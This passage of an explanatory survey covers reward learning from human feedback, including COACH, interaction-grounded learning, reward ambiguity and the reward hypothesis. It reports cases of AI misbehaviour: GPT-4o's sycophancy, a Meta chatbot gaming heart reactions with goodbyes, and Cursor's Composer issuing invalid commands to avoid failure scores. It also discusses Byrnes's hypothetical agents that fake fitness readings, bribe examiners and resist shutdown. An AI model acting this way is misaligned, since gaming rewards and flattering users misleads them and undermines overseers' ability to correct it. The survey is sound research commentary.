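In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested the second of these assumptions. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest path that avoided green squares. For two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the trainer's group. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route. On a scale from −50 to 50, trainers whose dog had behaved badly gave the first step of that route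 an average of 9.8. The average was −18.3 among trainers whose dog had behaved acceptably, taking this same route, and −10.8 among those whose dog had behaved well.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people judge an action against what the agent usually does. Reinforcement learning already has a quantity for this, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of carrying on as usual from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and then carrying on as usual. The advantage of the action is Q(s, a) − V(s). If a health assistant usually suggests plans worth 2, a plan worth 6 has an advantage of 4 and deserves praise. The same plan has an advantage of 0 once the assistant usually suggests plans worth 6, and −3 once it usually suggests plans worth 9.

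The advantage only roughly matches the feedback trainers gave in the experiment. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, but trainers punished it. They had seen examples of all three behaviours beforehand, so they may have been comparing the dog's route with the best one.

The team's own method, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage and uses it directly to make an action more or less likely. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) includes a proof that a version of COACH converges if the feedback equals the advantage. On a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, including following a ball and going back and forth between two objects. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. TAMER also tended to forget what it had learned, because it treats weak praise as a new,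 lower estimate of an action's value. After many rewards for staying still, a single further reward made the robot start moving. One of the researchers, who knew how both methods worked, did all the training, so the comparison doesn't show how well COACH would do with ordinary users.

These results are a problem for any outer level that treats satisfaction as a direct measure of quality. A user who has got used to a good plan may stop praising it. If the outer level treats the drop in praise as a drop in quality, it will change a reward function that was working well.

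### Reactions without labels

Sighs, frowns and brain signals are harder still to turn into reward, because nobody has told the agent which of them mean it acted well. In interaction-grounded learning, the agent has to work this out itself. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's signals. At each step the agent observes a situation, acts and records a reaction. It never sees the reward, which is 1 if the action was right and 0 if it was wrong.

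The agent learns a policy together with a decoder, which estimates the reward from the reaction. If it simply looked for the highest decoded reward, it could decide that every reaction means 1. So it looks for a policy and a decoder that make its decoded reward as much higher as possible than that of random behaviour. Xie and colleagues show that this difference equals:

(V(policy) − V(random)) × Δ

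V is how often a policy is right, and Δ is the decoder's average output after right actions minus its average output after wrong ones. A perfect decoder has a Δ of 1, and one that swaps smiles and frowns has a Δ of −1.

This creates a danger that the agent will learn both the policy and the decoder backwards. Suppose only one of ten possible actions is right, so random behaviour is right 10 percent of the time. A perfect policy with a perfect decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, while a policy and decoder that are both always wrong score (0 − 0.1) × −1 = 0.1. The correct pair scores higher, so the agent can tell the two apart. With only two actions, random behaviour is right half the time and both pairs score 0.5, so the agent cannot tell whether it is pleasing or annoying its user.

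The method therefore depends on random behaviour usually being bad. It also requires that reactions contain information about the reward and depend on nothing else, so that a pleased reaction looks the same whatever caused it. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) later relaxed this last condition in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, which allows the reaction to also depend on the action, as it may when a computer reads brain signals.

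In *Provably Efficient Interaction-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues let the meaning of a reaction depend on the situation, including who the user is. Their agent begins by acting at random and learns to guess from each reaction which action it had taken. If one action in ten is right for a given user, a pleased reaction identifies that action, whereas a displeased one leaves nine possibilities. The agent can therefore recognise approval by how much a reaction narrows down which action it took, even if one user shows approval by smiling and another by going quiet. The average shortfall from the best policy is guaranteed to shrink over time, but the method needs a period of random behaviour, which few people would accept from a health assistant.

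Neither extension covers cases where the meaning of a signal depends on the user and the action together, as when a user laughs with pleasure at a joke but in disbelief at a suggested 5 a.m. run. The methods also treat every step as separate, so they can learn that a reminder annoyed a user today, but not that the user will be glad of it next month.

### Different rewards that fit the same feedback

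Even an agent that had unlimited feedback and read it correctly might not know the reward, because several reward functions can fit the same data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible for each type of feedback.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does adding a bonus when the agent enters a situation and subtracting it when the agent leaves. In a fixed environment, most kinds of feedback determine the reward well enough for an agent to find the best policy.

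Error-free comparisons show the order of outcomes but not how far apart they are. In Knox's lecture, a successful drive has a reward of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The order is clearly right. With these rewards, a drive with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a crash has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the car would set off. If the reward for a crash were −200, the order would be the same, but the expected reward would be −11 and the car would stay parked. The agent could not learn which crash reward is right from any number of error-free comparisons between these three outcomes.

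Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make more mistakes when two rewards are close, so an agent can infer the size of the gap from the error rate. Skalse and colleagues point out that this requires unlimited data and people who make exactly the kind of mistakes the model assumes. It would also fail in practice for large gaps. With β at 1, people would choose the worse option about once in 22,000 comparisons for a gap of 10, and practically never for a gap of 50 or 200, so the agent would learn least about the most important outcomes. Asking people to choose between gambles works better, because their answers depend on how bad a crash is compared with how good a success is.

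A change in the world can make harmless ambiguity in a learned reward dangerous. Suppose an agent learns by watching a coach who suggests runs to a client, and the client finishes half of them. From the coach's choices, the agent can learn only the average reward of suggesting a run. A reward of 1 for a finished run and 0 for an abandoned one averages 0.5, and so does the reverse. In summer, when the client finishes nine runs out of ten, the averages become 0.9 and 0.1, respectively. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in general, a reward learned from such choices could have any average value for the actions whose effects have changed.

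Directly comparing a finished run with an abandoned one would settle this example. A second kind of feedback helps if it is ambiguous in a different way from the first, but most kinds are ambiguous in similar ways. Feedback from several environments helps more. A long stream of experience has an advantage here, because an assistant that stays with someone for years would see their circumstances change many times. It may still get things wrong after each change until it learns better.

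### Telling wants from mistakes

All these methods assume that people's choices tend to match what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer can't confirm this from behaviour alone, even knowing exactly what a person would do in every situation.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Suppose someone picks cake over salad. They might be rational and value cake at 1 and salad at 0. They might also value cake at −1 and salad at 0 and be anti-rational, always choosing the worst option available. In symbols, the anti-rational planner −p does to any reward whatever p would do to its opposite:

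−p(R) = p(−R), and therefore −p(−R) = p(R)

A person who picks cake may want it, or may dislike it and always act against their own wants. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, but a helpful assistant should serve the cake if the first is true and hide it if the second is. The person may also want nothing and pick cake by reflex. In fact, any reward function can fit any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, the process that turns wants into actions. Asking the person doesn't help, because their answer is also behaviour, and someone who dislikes cake but always acts against their own wants would say that they love it.

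Armstrong and Mindermann show that this sort of problem can't be solved in the usual scientific way, by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Changing a rational person with reward R into an anti-rational one with reward −R adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the two explanations are about equally simple. The explanation in which the person wants nothing is among the simplest possible, because its program only has to list the behaviour.

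The true explanation is probably longer, since it has to include people's actual biases. For example, the last digits of someone's social security number can affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has a complete account of human biases and so nobody can measure its length. The problem of the minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

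People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about it. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they can do so because they share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. An agent needs some of these assumptions too. The most common one is that people are roughly rational and make random mistakes, as in the formula for choices above. This rules out the explanation that people are anti-rational, but leaves the kind of ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues describe.

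Many human mistakes are systematic. If somebody stays up until one every night looking at their phone and regrets it every morning, an agent that assumes mistakes are random will infer that they prefer the phone to sleep. Researchers have built models that allow for particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infer the bias and the preferences together, but each model works only for the biases its designers thought of.

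A designer could instead trust what people say on reflection over what they do on impulse. This is sensible but not completely reliable, because people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Silver and Sutton make a similar assumption when they treat reported satisfaction as a sign that things are going well. Interaction-grounded learning assumes that random behaviour is usually bad, which helps prevent the agent from learning to treat good outcomes as bad and bad ones as good.

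Language models are trained on text that contains many human judgements about regret, temptation and error, although their designers still have to decide that the models should act on them. An agent that starts without human data has no such judgements and can't infer them from behaviour alone.

### Whether one number is enough

The inner level of the two-level scheme maximises a single number, regardless of how the agent learns its reward. This follows the reward hypothesis, which Sutton has long defended and which holds that people can express any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a reward.

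In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, some of which may be uncertain. They prove that a reward function that looks only at the most recent step can express these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
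| Completeness | The person can rank any two prospects or is indifferent between them | Being unable to rank a longer life against more time with family |
| Transitivity | Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Preferring walks to runs, runs to swims and swims to walks |
| Independence | Mixing both options with the same chance of a third doesn't reverse the preference | A cap on the overall risk of injury |
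| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one | Refusing even the tiniest risk of death for any gain in fitness |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience before two futures multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | Wanting a hard workout only after an easy day |

The discount factor can vary from step to step, which makes the result more general than the usual formula with a fixed γ.

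A reasonable goal that caps the risk of injury can be impossible to express as a reward function. Suppose a user wants to get as fit as possible with at most a 10 percent risk of injury. Brisk walking adds 2 points of fitness with a 5 percent risk, and hard training adds 5 points with a 15 percent risk, so the user prefers walking. Now suppose a coin flip decides between the chosen plan and complete rest, which has no benefit and no risk. Choosing walking now adds 1 point on average with a 2.5 percent risk, and choosing hard training adds 2.5 points with a 7.5 percent risk. Both are under the cap, so the user now prefers hard training, and no single reward function can reproduce both choices.

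Instead of capping injuries, the user could set a penalty for them, which a designer would subtract from the reward. This is reasonable for sore muscles, but many people would not want an assistant to accept a serious injury in exchange for enough extra fitness. A cap is also easier to check than a penalty.

Completeness is also a strong requirement, because it means that a person must either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Someone who can't choose between a longer life and more time with family isn't necessarily indifferent. If they were, a slight improvement to one option would settle the matter, and it often doesn't. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means rejecting the idea that some goods are incomparable. A reward network will still produce a number for each option, and no one will be able to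 tell from those numbers that the user couldn't compare them.

The fifth condition is easier to work around. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation, the action and sometimes the situation that follows. They found simple tasks that no such reward can express, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do. A fitness version is a user who wants one hard session a day, in the morning or the evening, but not both and not neither. If the reward for the evening can't depend on what happened in the morning, then:

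(hard, easy) + (easy, hard) = (hard, hard) + (easy, easy)

Both sides are sums of the same four rewards, so if each of the two good days has the highest possible total, each of the two bad days must have it too.

When Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, nearly every setting produced some tasks that had no suitable reward. The reward hypothesis still holds in many of these cases if the agent can remember more. Once the description of the evening includes what the user did in the morning, an ordinary reward can express the task. Silver and Sutton's reward network could have such a memory, although rewards that depend on a long history are much harder to learn.

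Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

Designers can also keep several rewards separate. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Separate rewards can express goals that a single reward can't, such as caps and strict priorities, and they let a user see which goal the agent is failing to meet. But the taxi still has to decide whether to brake, so somebody has to choose a rule for combining the rewards. If that rule meets all five conditions, a single reward could have replaced them. The case for separate rewards is therefore strongest when people want a cap or a strict priority, and weakest when they just haven't decided on the weights.

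### Feedback from several people

Pooling feedback can hide disagreement. Suppose 60 percent of users always prefer plan A to plan B and the other 40 percent always prefer plan B. A Bradley–Terry model trained on all their answers gives A a reward about 0.4 higher than B, the same gap it would find for one person who chose A 60 percent of the time. The comparisons also don't measure how much each user gains or loses, so the model would miss it if plan A were a little more fun for the majority but painful for the minority. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment*, list conflicting judgements among the basic difficulties of training language models on human feedback.

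A group's preferences can also violate the conditions for a reward function even when each member's preferences satisfy them. Suppose one person ranks three plans A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function can match these majority preferences, so the designer has to decide whose preferences to override. Jeon and colleagues consider it an open problem how to do this ethically. They also point out that letting users adjust the reward takes control away from designers, which may be fine for a home robot but not for a car that shares the road with other people.

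## Products already trained on their users' reactions

Video sites, chatbots and programming tools already learn from the reactions of millions of people, so their developers have had to decide which reactions to count and how much weight to give each. None of the products described here runs the full two-level scheme, because engineers still make most changes to the reward by hand. But these products show what tends to happen when a system is trained on a reaction.

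### Recommenders that predict satisfaction

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products each person sees, are the working systems most similar to the two-level scheme because they have plenty of data on what people do and a little on how satisfied they are. Designers can use the satisfaction data to correct a reward based on behaviour.

Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe such a system in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*. They first presented it at a workshop in 2021. They don't name the large commercial platform where Google tested it, but the system extends a recommender that Google built for YouTube. A survey asks people to rate, from one to five, something they recently watched or read. Only about 2 percent reply, so the platform records thousands of clicks and viewing times for every rating. Across more than two million rated interactions, people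 who had finished the same share of an item often rated it very differently.

To fill the gaps, a second network learns to predict whether a person would have given an item four or five. The reward is the measured engagement multiplied by this predicted probability, and it drops to zero if the probability is below 0.75. Suppose a sensational video would hold someone for 10 minutes with a 60 percent chance of a good rating, and a documentary would hold them for 6 minutes with a 90 percent chance. Multiplication alone would give the sensational video the higher reward, 6.0 compared with 5.4, but the cut-off reduces it to 0. In live tests, multiplication alone reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. Adding the cut-off did both.

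The main test ran for over a month, and the system kept training on interactions less than a day old. Satisfying engagement was 0.23 percent higher than under a reward based only on engagement, and unsatisfying engagement was 0.93 percent lower. Dislikes, which were not part of the reward, fell by 1.11 percent. Christakopoulou and colleagues list no measure that got worse. The effects are small, perhaps because the new reward trained only one of the models that propose items, and a separate model still ranked the final list. The engagement figures depend on a third network's predictions of satisfaction, because too few people answer surveys for such small changes to be detected in their answers. Among the survey answers, ratings of one and two fell by 1.89 percent.

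Here the engineers chose the formula and the cut-off, so they did most of what the outer level is meant to do. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a short-video recommender whose reward is closer to the weighted sum in the fitness example. The reward adds up viewing time, likes, shares and comments, and the designers set each weight by how that behaviour relates to the time people later spend in the app. They call the goal long-term satisfaction, but it would also count a person who can't stop using the app as a success.

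### What platforms have learned about engagement

Platforms use engagement because it keeps people coming back and because, as the researcher Ziv Epstein told Stanford University (2026), it is easy to measure. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from published studies, leaked documents and a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, the time those users spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months.

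Five of the seven platforms also used surveys about individual items. One reported that its predictions of users' answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, where 1 would be perfect. Such predictions can improve a feed on average while often being wrong about a particular person. A company can also change what its users appear to want by asking a different question. Platforms often got different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the second question because the answers matched its own measures of misinformation.

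Cunningham and colleagues also found cases where the early effects later reversed. After YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5 percent at three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. Facebook removed several quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, who saw about 0.4 percent more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. An outer level that updated every month would have adjusted in the wrong direction both times, as it would with the fitness plan that users hate for four weeks and then enjoy.

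General well-being is even harder to use as a signal. Over one to six months, large changes to ranking usually shifted broad measures of attitudes and well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, a very small effect. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between those with and without a redesigned feed. Cunningham and colleagues warn that these results don't prove that feeds have no effect on well-being. With measured effects this small, though, a reward network trained on how people feel about their lives would learn very little from any one change.

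### The audit of Twitter's ranking

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined whether people want to see what they react to. They studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm, and they also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like each one.

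The tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers with a lower opinion of those opponents. Readers still liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. They preferred the chronological tweets only when the subject was politics, by 0.18, and the gap in anger was also widest there, at 0.75.

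Milli and colleagues then simulated a remedy by ranking each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person had asked for. The result was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility sharply without this bias. The engagement algorithm had picked about half of this small pool of tweets, so a platform with millions of posts to choose from might get a different result. The audit also captured a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

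The tie-breaking rule came from the researchers, not from users' reactions. A later experiment by researchers at Northwestern University (2026) also relied on a designer's judgement. It compared three feeds over two months, one of which gave less prominence to very frequent posters and to posts likely to be toxic. Users of that feed saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

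### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company started withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to existing rewards for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed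 one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. It also didn't say how old the ratings were when it trained on them.

The results of OpenAI's standard tests were good, but none of the tests measured flattery. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to random groups of users, those who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well. After two days of wider use, the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and restored the previous version over about 24 hours on Monday. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

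An outer level that received only the ratings and the A/B results would have kept this update. Testers whose opinions were not part of the reward gave the early warning, and OpenAI now lets such opinions block a release even when the measurements look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. The case against thumbs-down data is weaker, since OpenAI finds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

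### Hearts and complaints

A Meta experiment isolates the effect of user reactions much better. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can add to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a network on a million logged replies to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight of predicted hearts in the reward. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. Each version trained for a day or two and then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

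| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People often add a heart as they leave a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training therefore favoured goodbyes whether or not the user was leaving, a simple case of specification gaming. The chatbot with the highest weight on hearts kept saying goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

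The heart predictor was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. The team relied on the separate safety reward to offset this, but safety scores still fell somewhat. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the training maintained helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 16 percent drop in the helpfulness score. That score came from another reward model, so it is only an estimate of how useful the answers were.

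The researchers found the goodbyes by reading conversations and counting words. They could not have detected the goodbyes from the number of hearts, which kept rising. They had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They don't report whether the versions trained on hearts led more people to return.

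A complaint contains far more information than a heart reaction. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project partly inspired by Silver and Sutton, studied over a million logged conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27 percent of their messages, users tried a request again and included some feedback, such as a demand for more detail. Just 1.25 percent of messages were praise. In one of the paper's methods, a model rewrites the answer to address the complaint, and training makes answers like the rewrite more likely. In another, a model summarises what each user tends to want, and a reward model uses the summary to choose between possible answers.

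Both methods beat the alternatives tested at following instructions and suiting individual users. When simulated users pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong, training on the rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. But the study used old logs, not a live product where new complaints could change the model. Jin and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's answers with a Llama model's, so the users who complained had never seen the answers that the training corrected.

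In their sample of 5,000 users, 84.5 percent seemed to prefer a serious, professional tone and 4.9 percent a casual, friendly one. These were ChatGPT users, and Meta's users may well want something different. Still, a company that judged tone by the one reply in a thousand that gets a heart could easily make its chatbot bubblier than most people would like.

### Programming tools that retrain within hours

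Cursor's programming tools come closest to continual learning from users. In September 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how the company trains Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average:

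0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab should therefore make a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent and make none otherwise. The company releases a new version, collects reactions and is ready for the next training step within two hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. For the same number of requests, programmers would accept about 1 percent more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

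Acceptance has its own weaknesses as a target. GitHub originally optimised its rival tool, Copilot, for acceptance rate, but found that this could favour lots of short, simple suggestions. Developers complained, and GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a switch to measures that include how much of the suggested code people keep. Users also can't react when a system offers nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a system rewarded for visible acceptance will favour moments when people easily say yes, and may miss people who needed help but never got an offer.

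By March 2026 Cursor was training Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands, in a similar way. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that users usually react within an hour and that a new version can be ready every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

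Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Its engineers had been discarding examples in which it issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. They fixed this by counting these as failures. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

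Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in a live product than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get work done and will object. The argument is persuasive for faults that users can see within the hour. But an edit that introduced a security hole nobody discovered for six months would look successful, because the code stayed in place.

### Assistants that learn on the job

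Most training lets an agent attempt the same task many times. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) deals with office agents that get one attempt and one piece of feedback before the user moves on. Such an agent can change its weights, its stored notes or both. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that keep their weights fixed and update their memory after each task, sometimes from a single bit recording whether the result was right. An agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps an explicit record of the user's preferences and revises it when, say, their favourite drink changes. A person can read and correct this written record much more easily than a change spread over millions of weights.

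Coco, an assistant described in *Deep Personalization* (2026), watches what someone does on their computer and offers help. It scores each offer 1 if the user accepts it and 0 if they reject it, and periodically uses these scores to update a small set of added weights or the written rules in its instructions. When Coco stays silent, it also checks what the user does next for signs that help would have been welcome. This partly addresses the problem of missing reactions, though its designers acknowledge that these signs are guesses about what the user wanted.

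### What would change with a more capable agent

Silver and Sutton could reply that a thumbs-up or a heart is often human prejudgement, because people click before they have acted on the answer. These cases partly support them. The flattery and the goodbyes came from instant reactions to text, while Cursor's gains came from code that people kept and Google's from ratings of things people had already watched. But Composer also exploited a reward based on real use, so grounding feedback this way reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

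The repairs also support the proposal. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and Cursor corrected its reward each time. A more capable agent should understand complaints better than these systems do. Cursor's engineers also expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result.

However, the repairs depended on conditions that might not hold for a long-running personal agent. Tab chooses a single edit, and a recommender chooses from a catalogue, so their mistakes are narrow and appear quickly. An agent that manages someone's health or money for a year has many more ways to earn a good reaction, including by influencing the person who gives it. Restoring an old version of ChatGPT restored its old behaviour, but restoring last month's version of a personal agent would erase a month of learning and would not recover the money it had spent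 or recall the messages it had sent.

Companies also find faults by comparing large groups of users. Meta's 9.7 percent rise in hearts was only just statistically significant, even with a million prompts per version. Someone with their own agent has no comparison group and gives few ratings, so they could easily fail to notice the agent gradually becoming more flattering. Pooling data from many users would help detect faults that affect many of them, but not those that depend on one person's habits.

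*Position* (2026), a paper on deployed reinforcement learning, argues that agents should keep learning from their rewards, and that waiting for people to decide when to update them wastes performance. That is probably true if the reward is the measure of performance. But at OpenAI, Meta and Cursor, people had to step in because the reward was wrong. An agent that updated itself without them would have kept learning from the faulty reward.

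## When measured signals and the user's aim come apart

Researchers use the terms "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" for cases where an agent gets a high reward in a way its designer did not want. Steven Byrnes argues that every reward function of the kind Silver and Sutton describe would favour behaviour nobody wants. He expects that once agents are capable enough, people will no longer be able to fix a faulty reward the way OpenAI, Meta and Cursor did.

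In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes uses Silver and Sutton's own examples. An agent rewarded for steps on a wearable tracker could take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. It could raise the sleep score by drugging the user. It could force the user to do endless cardio training "on pain of death", and stop anyone from switching it off. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could make copies of itself to earn or steal money for tutors and research, or simply bribe or threaten the examiner.

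The paint shaker and the bribe make a measurement false. Forced exercise would actually improve the user's heart rate and step count, so those measurements would be accurate. Better sensors would therefore help against the paint shaker but not against forced exercise, where the problem is that the reward doesn't account for the user's freedom.

### Faking the fitness scores

After the user complained about the late runs, the fitness assistant's weights were 0.3 for heart health, 0.5 for sleep and 0.2 for steps, and plan B scored 0.68. Suppose the assistant finds the paint shaker. The shaker produces a perfect step count during the day, and the tracker records perfect sleep at night because it is lying still. The tracker detects no pulse, so the heart score is 0.

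| | Heart | Sleep | Steps | Reward with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | Reward with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Tracker on the shaker | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| All three readings faked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The shaker narrowly beats plan B. When the user complains that the tracker is missing, the outer level can fix this by moving a little weight from sleep to heart health, which puts plan B ahead again.

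Changing the weights can't fix the last row. If the assistant learns to alter all three readings before they reach the reward network, it can set each one to 1 and get the maximum reward under any non-negative weights that add up to 1. If a weight were negative, the assistant would set that reading to 0 instead. An agent that controls every input to a reward function can always produce the inputs that score highest.

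Byrnes imagines an outer level that sets the weights on 100 measurements, such as body mass index, company profits and Facebook likes. He calls this family of reward functions a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every setting rewards dangerous behaviour, even a very good method of choosing between settings is useless.

That conclusion follows from the premise that every setting is bad, so the dispute is about whether that premise is true. In the fitness example, every setting is bad because the agent can fake every input and nothing in the reward function would reveal it. A monthly check-up would change this if the doctor sent the results straight to the reward network and the agent could not influence the doctor.

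Byrnes supports his claim with examples. He also asks for an actual reward function and promises to show how an agent could game it, but this doesn't prove that no good one exists. He admits that he may have misunderstood the two-level scheme. The reward network also receives the agent's conversations with the user, so it could in principle learn to penalise taking the tracker away. Byrnes replies that putting a learning algorithm inside the reward function changes how an agent can game it but doesn't prevent the gaming.

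In a comment under *Reward function design: a starter pack*, Byrnes says he thinks designers lack a family of reward functions in which at least some produce good agents. He agrees that they might then need trial and error to find the right settings, but he worries that an agent could behave well in tests and differently in the real world. For example, it might learn compassion for other AIs but not for people.

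In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver answers that an agent that began to cause distress would receive feedback about it and change its mix of signals. He adds that making this safe needs an enormous amount of research. His answer is reasonable for harm that people notice early and can still reverse, provided the agent can't gain more by pressuring them to say they are happy.

### When a proxy can't be gamed

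A proxy is a reward function that stands in for what somebody really wants, which researchers call the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy can never make things worse. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

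J is the average return of a policy. The proxy is unhackable if no such pair exists.

As with the self-driving car's crash penalty, a proxy can rank outcomes in the right order and still favor the wrong behavior. Suppose rest, walks and runs are worth 0, 6 and 10 to a user, and the proxy scores them 0, 4 and 10. An assistant that flips a coin between runs and rest averages 5 on both scales. The coin flip therefore scores higher than walks on the proxy (5 against 4), even though it is worth less to the user (5 against 6).

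Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the agent can choose any randomised policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or score them all the same. This still holds if the agent considers only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

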